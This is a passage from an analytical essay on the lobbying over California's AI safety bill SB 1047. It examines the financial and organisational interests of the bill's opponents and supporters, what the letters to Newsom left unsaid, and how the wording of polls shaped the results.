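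Their method would have missed most of the dependence described above. To filter out mass campaigns, they removed texts that were more than 90 percent alike, and no two of the thirteen documents come close to that. NVCA shares one sentence with the June letter, and the L.A. Area Chamber shares one claim with Lofgren. The method also excluded attachments shorter than two pages, which would have removed the 76 messages to Newsom. It does not account for why a commenter cited a source, so a footnote to a politician's opinion counts the same as a footnote to an experiment.

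### Interests on both sides

In Andreessen Horowitz's letter, Ramaswamy wrote that the firm had over $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers. He offered this as a reason to trust the firm's judgment, but the investments also give it a financial reason to oppose rules that could reduce their value.

Li's interest was less visible. Lovely points out that Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her new AI company, valued at about $1 billion. Neither her op-ed nor the author's note in Fortune mentions the company. The bill's main duties would have applied to it only if it trained or fine-tuned a model above the thresholds, but readers should still have been told, especially as Pelosi presented Li as an academic. The *Open Letter* has similar gaps. It lists LeCun as a professor at New York University, though he was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Stoica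 as a Berkeley professor, without mentioning Databricks, the company he co-founded. Three people who worked for Andreessen Horowitz or its cryptocurrency arm signed under the firm's name.

Supporters had interests too. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gives the fullest account of them, and he relies on anonymous sources in a movement he openly belongs to. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was also a safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI. He gave up about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest. One signer of the *Open Letter* was probably thinking of cases like this when he told Newsom that supporters had "set up their own companies to benefit" from the bill. The Center had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends heavily on AI safety. The foundation is closely associated with effective altruism,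 a movement that tries to do the most good with its money.

Musk would have had to comply with the bill at xAI, but so would his rivals at OpenAI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill, but its letter to Newsom seemed to Alexander to be mostly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs, which SB 1047 did not address. The Economic Security Project, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted the public computing cluster. None of this is disreputable, but it means that the list of endorsers, like the list of opponents, was not a list of independent judgments about catastrophic risk.

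The most informative endorsements came from people who had something to lose. Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for them. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, and their current employees gained little by contradicting them in public. Signatures from former employees are weaker evidence, as are those from staff at Anthropic, which by then leaned toward the bill. Staff who agreed with their employers had less reason to organize, though a few signed the *Open Letter*, including Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI.

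A writer's interests matter more for some claims than for others. Ramaswamy was right that the July definition of a full shutdown was badly drafted, and readers can confirm this from the text without trusting him. But when he predicted that the bill would cover many startups, he asked readers to rely on the firm's "keen insight" into the technology, and the firm's investments are a good reason for caution about that claim. Similarly, Hendrycks's affiliations don't affect whether a covered developer could run a given test, but they do matter in deciding how much weight to give his opinion that the danger is urgent.

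Alexander goes further and attributes the veto itself to the influence of interested parties. He reports that the investor Ron Conway, one of Newsom's biggest donors, apparently lobbied against the bill. He has no direct evidence that this caused the veto, and he admits he does not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill.

### What a missing premise can show

Six of the thirteen documents don't address whether AI could cause a catastrophe. This omission doesn't show whether their writers were worried about one, because people who write to a governor choose arguments that might persuade him.

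The letters appeal to their recipients' own statements. The CalChamber coalition quoted Newsom's warning, from a symposium at Berkeley, about the danger "if we over-regulate". The *Open Letter* begins "As you have said time and time again". Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face quoted Wiener in their letter to him. A writer who thought catastrophic AI risk was nonsense might well have left that opinion out of a letter to a governor who had signed an executive order on AI's risks, and a writer who feared catastrophe might have left that out to avoid helping the bill.

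Two organizations in the set played down the danger from AI in one document but did not address it in another. Ramaswamy avoided the subject in a legal letter to Wiener, while his colleague Midha, speaking for the same firm to a general audience, dismissed such worries as mostly science fiction. CalChamber did not mention the danger in its August 9 article for members, but four weeks later it told Newsom that the threats did not appear imminent.

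No opponent published an estimate of what compliance would cost. That omission is informative because a dollar figure would have helped every one of them, and Andreessen Horowitz could easily have included one, since it had fourteen pages, a legal department and access to the accounts of AI companies. The most likely explanation is that nobody had a figure both large enough to impress and solid enough to defend. Companies may have had estimates and kept them confidential, but they would have had more reason to hide an embarrassingly low number than an alarmingly high one.

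Supporters also chose their arguments to suit the reader. ParentsTogether Action (2024) addressed Newsom "As a parent yourself" and wrote about social media and gun violence, which the bill did not address. Bengio and colleagues stressed what the bill left out, such as a licensing regime, since a governor worried about overregulation would want to hear that. They said little about costs, but that does not mean they thought there were none.

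Polls about the bill had the same problem, because the sponsor chooses the question. Alexander describes a poll from opponents whose wording pushed people toward rejecting the bill. After complaints, people from both sides agreed on a neutral wording, and Californians then favored the bill by 62 percent to 25. That result doesn't show whether anyone's premises were true.
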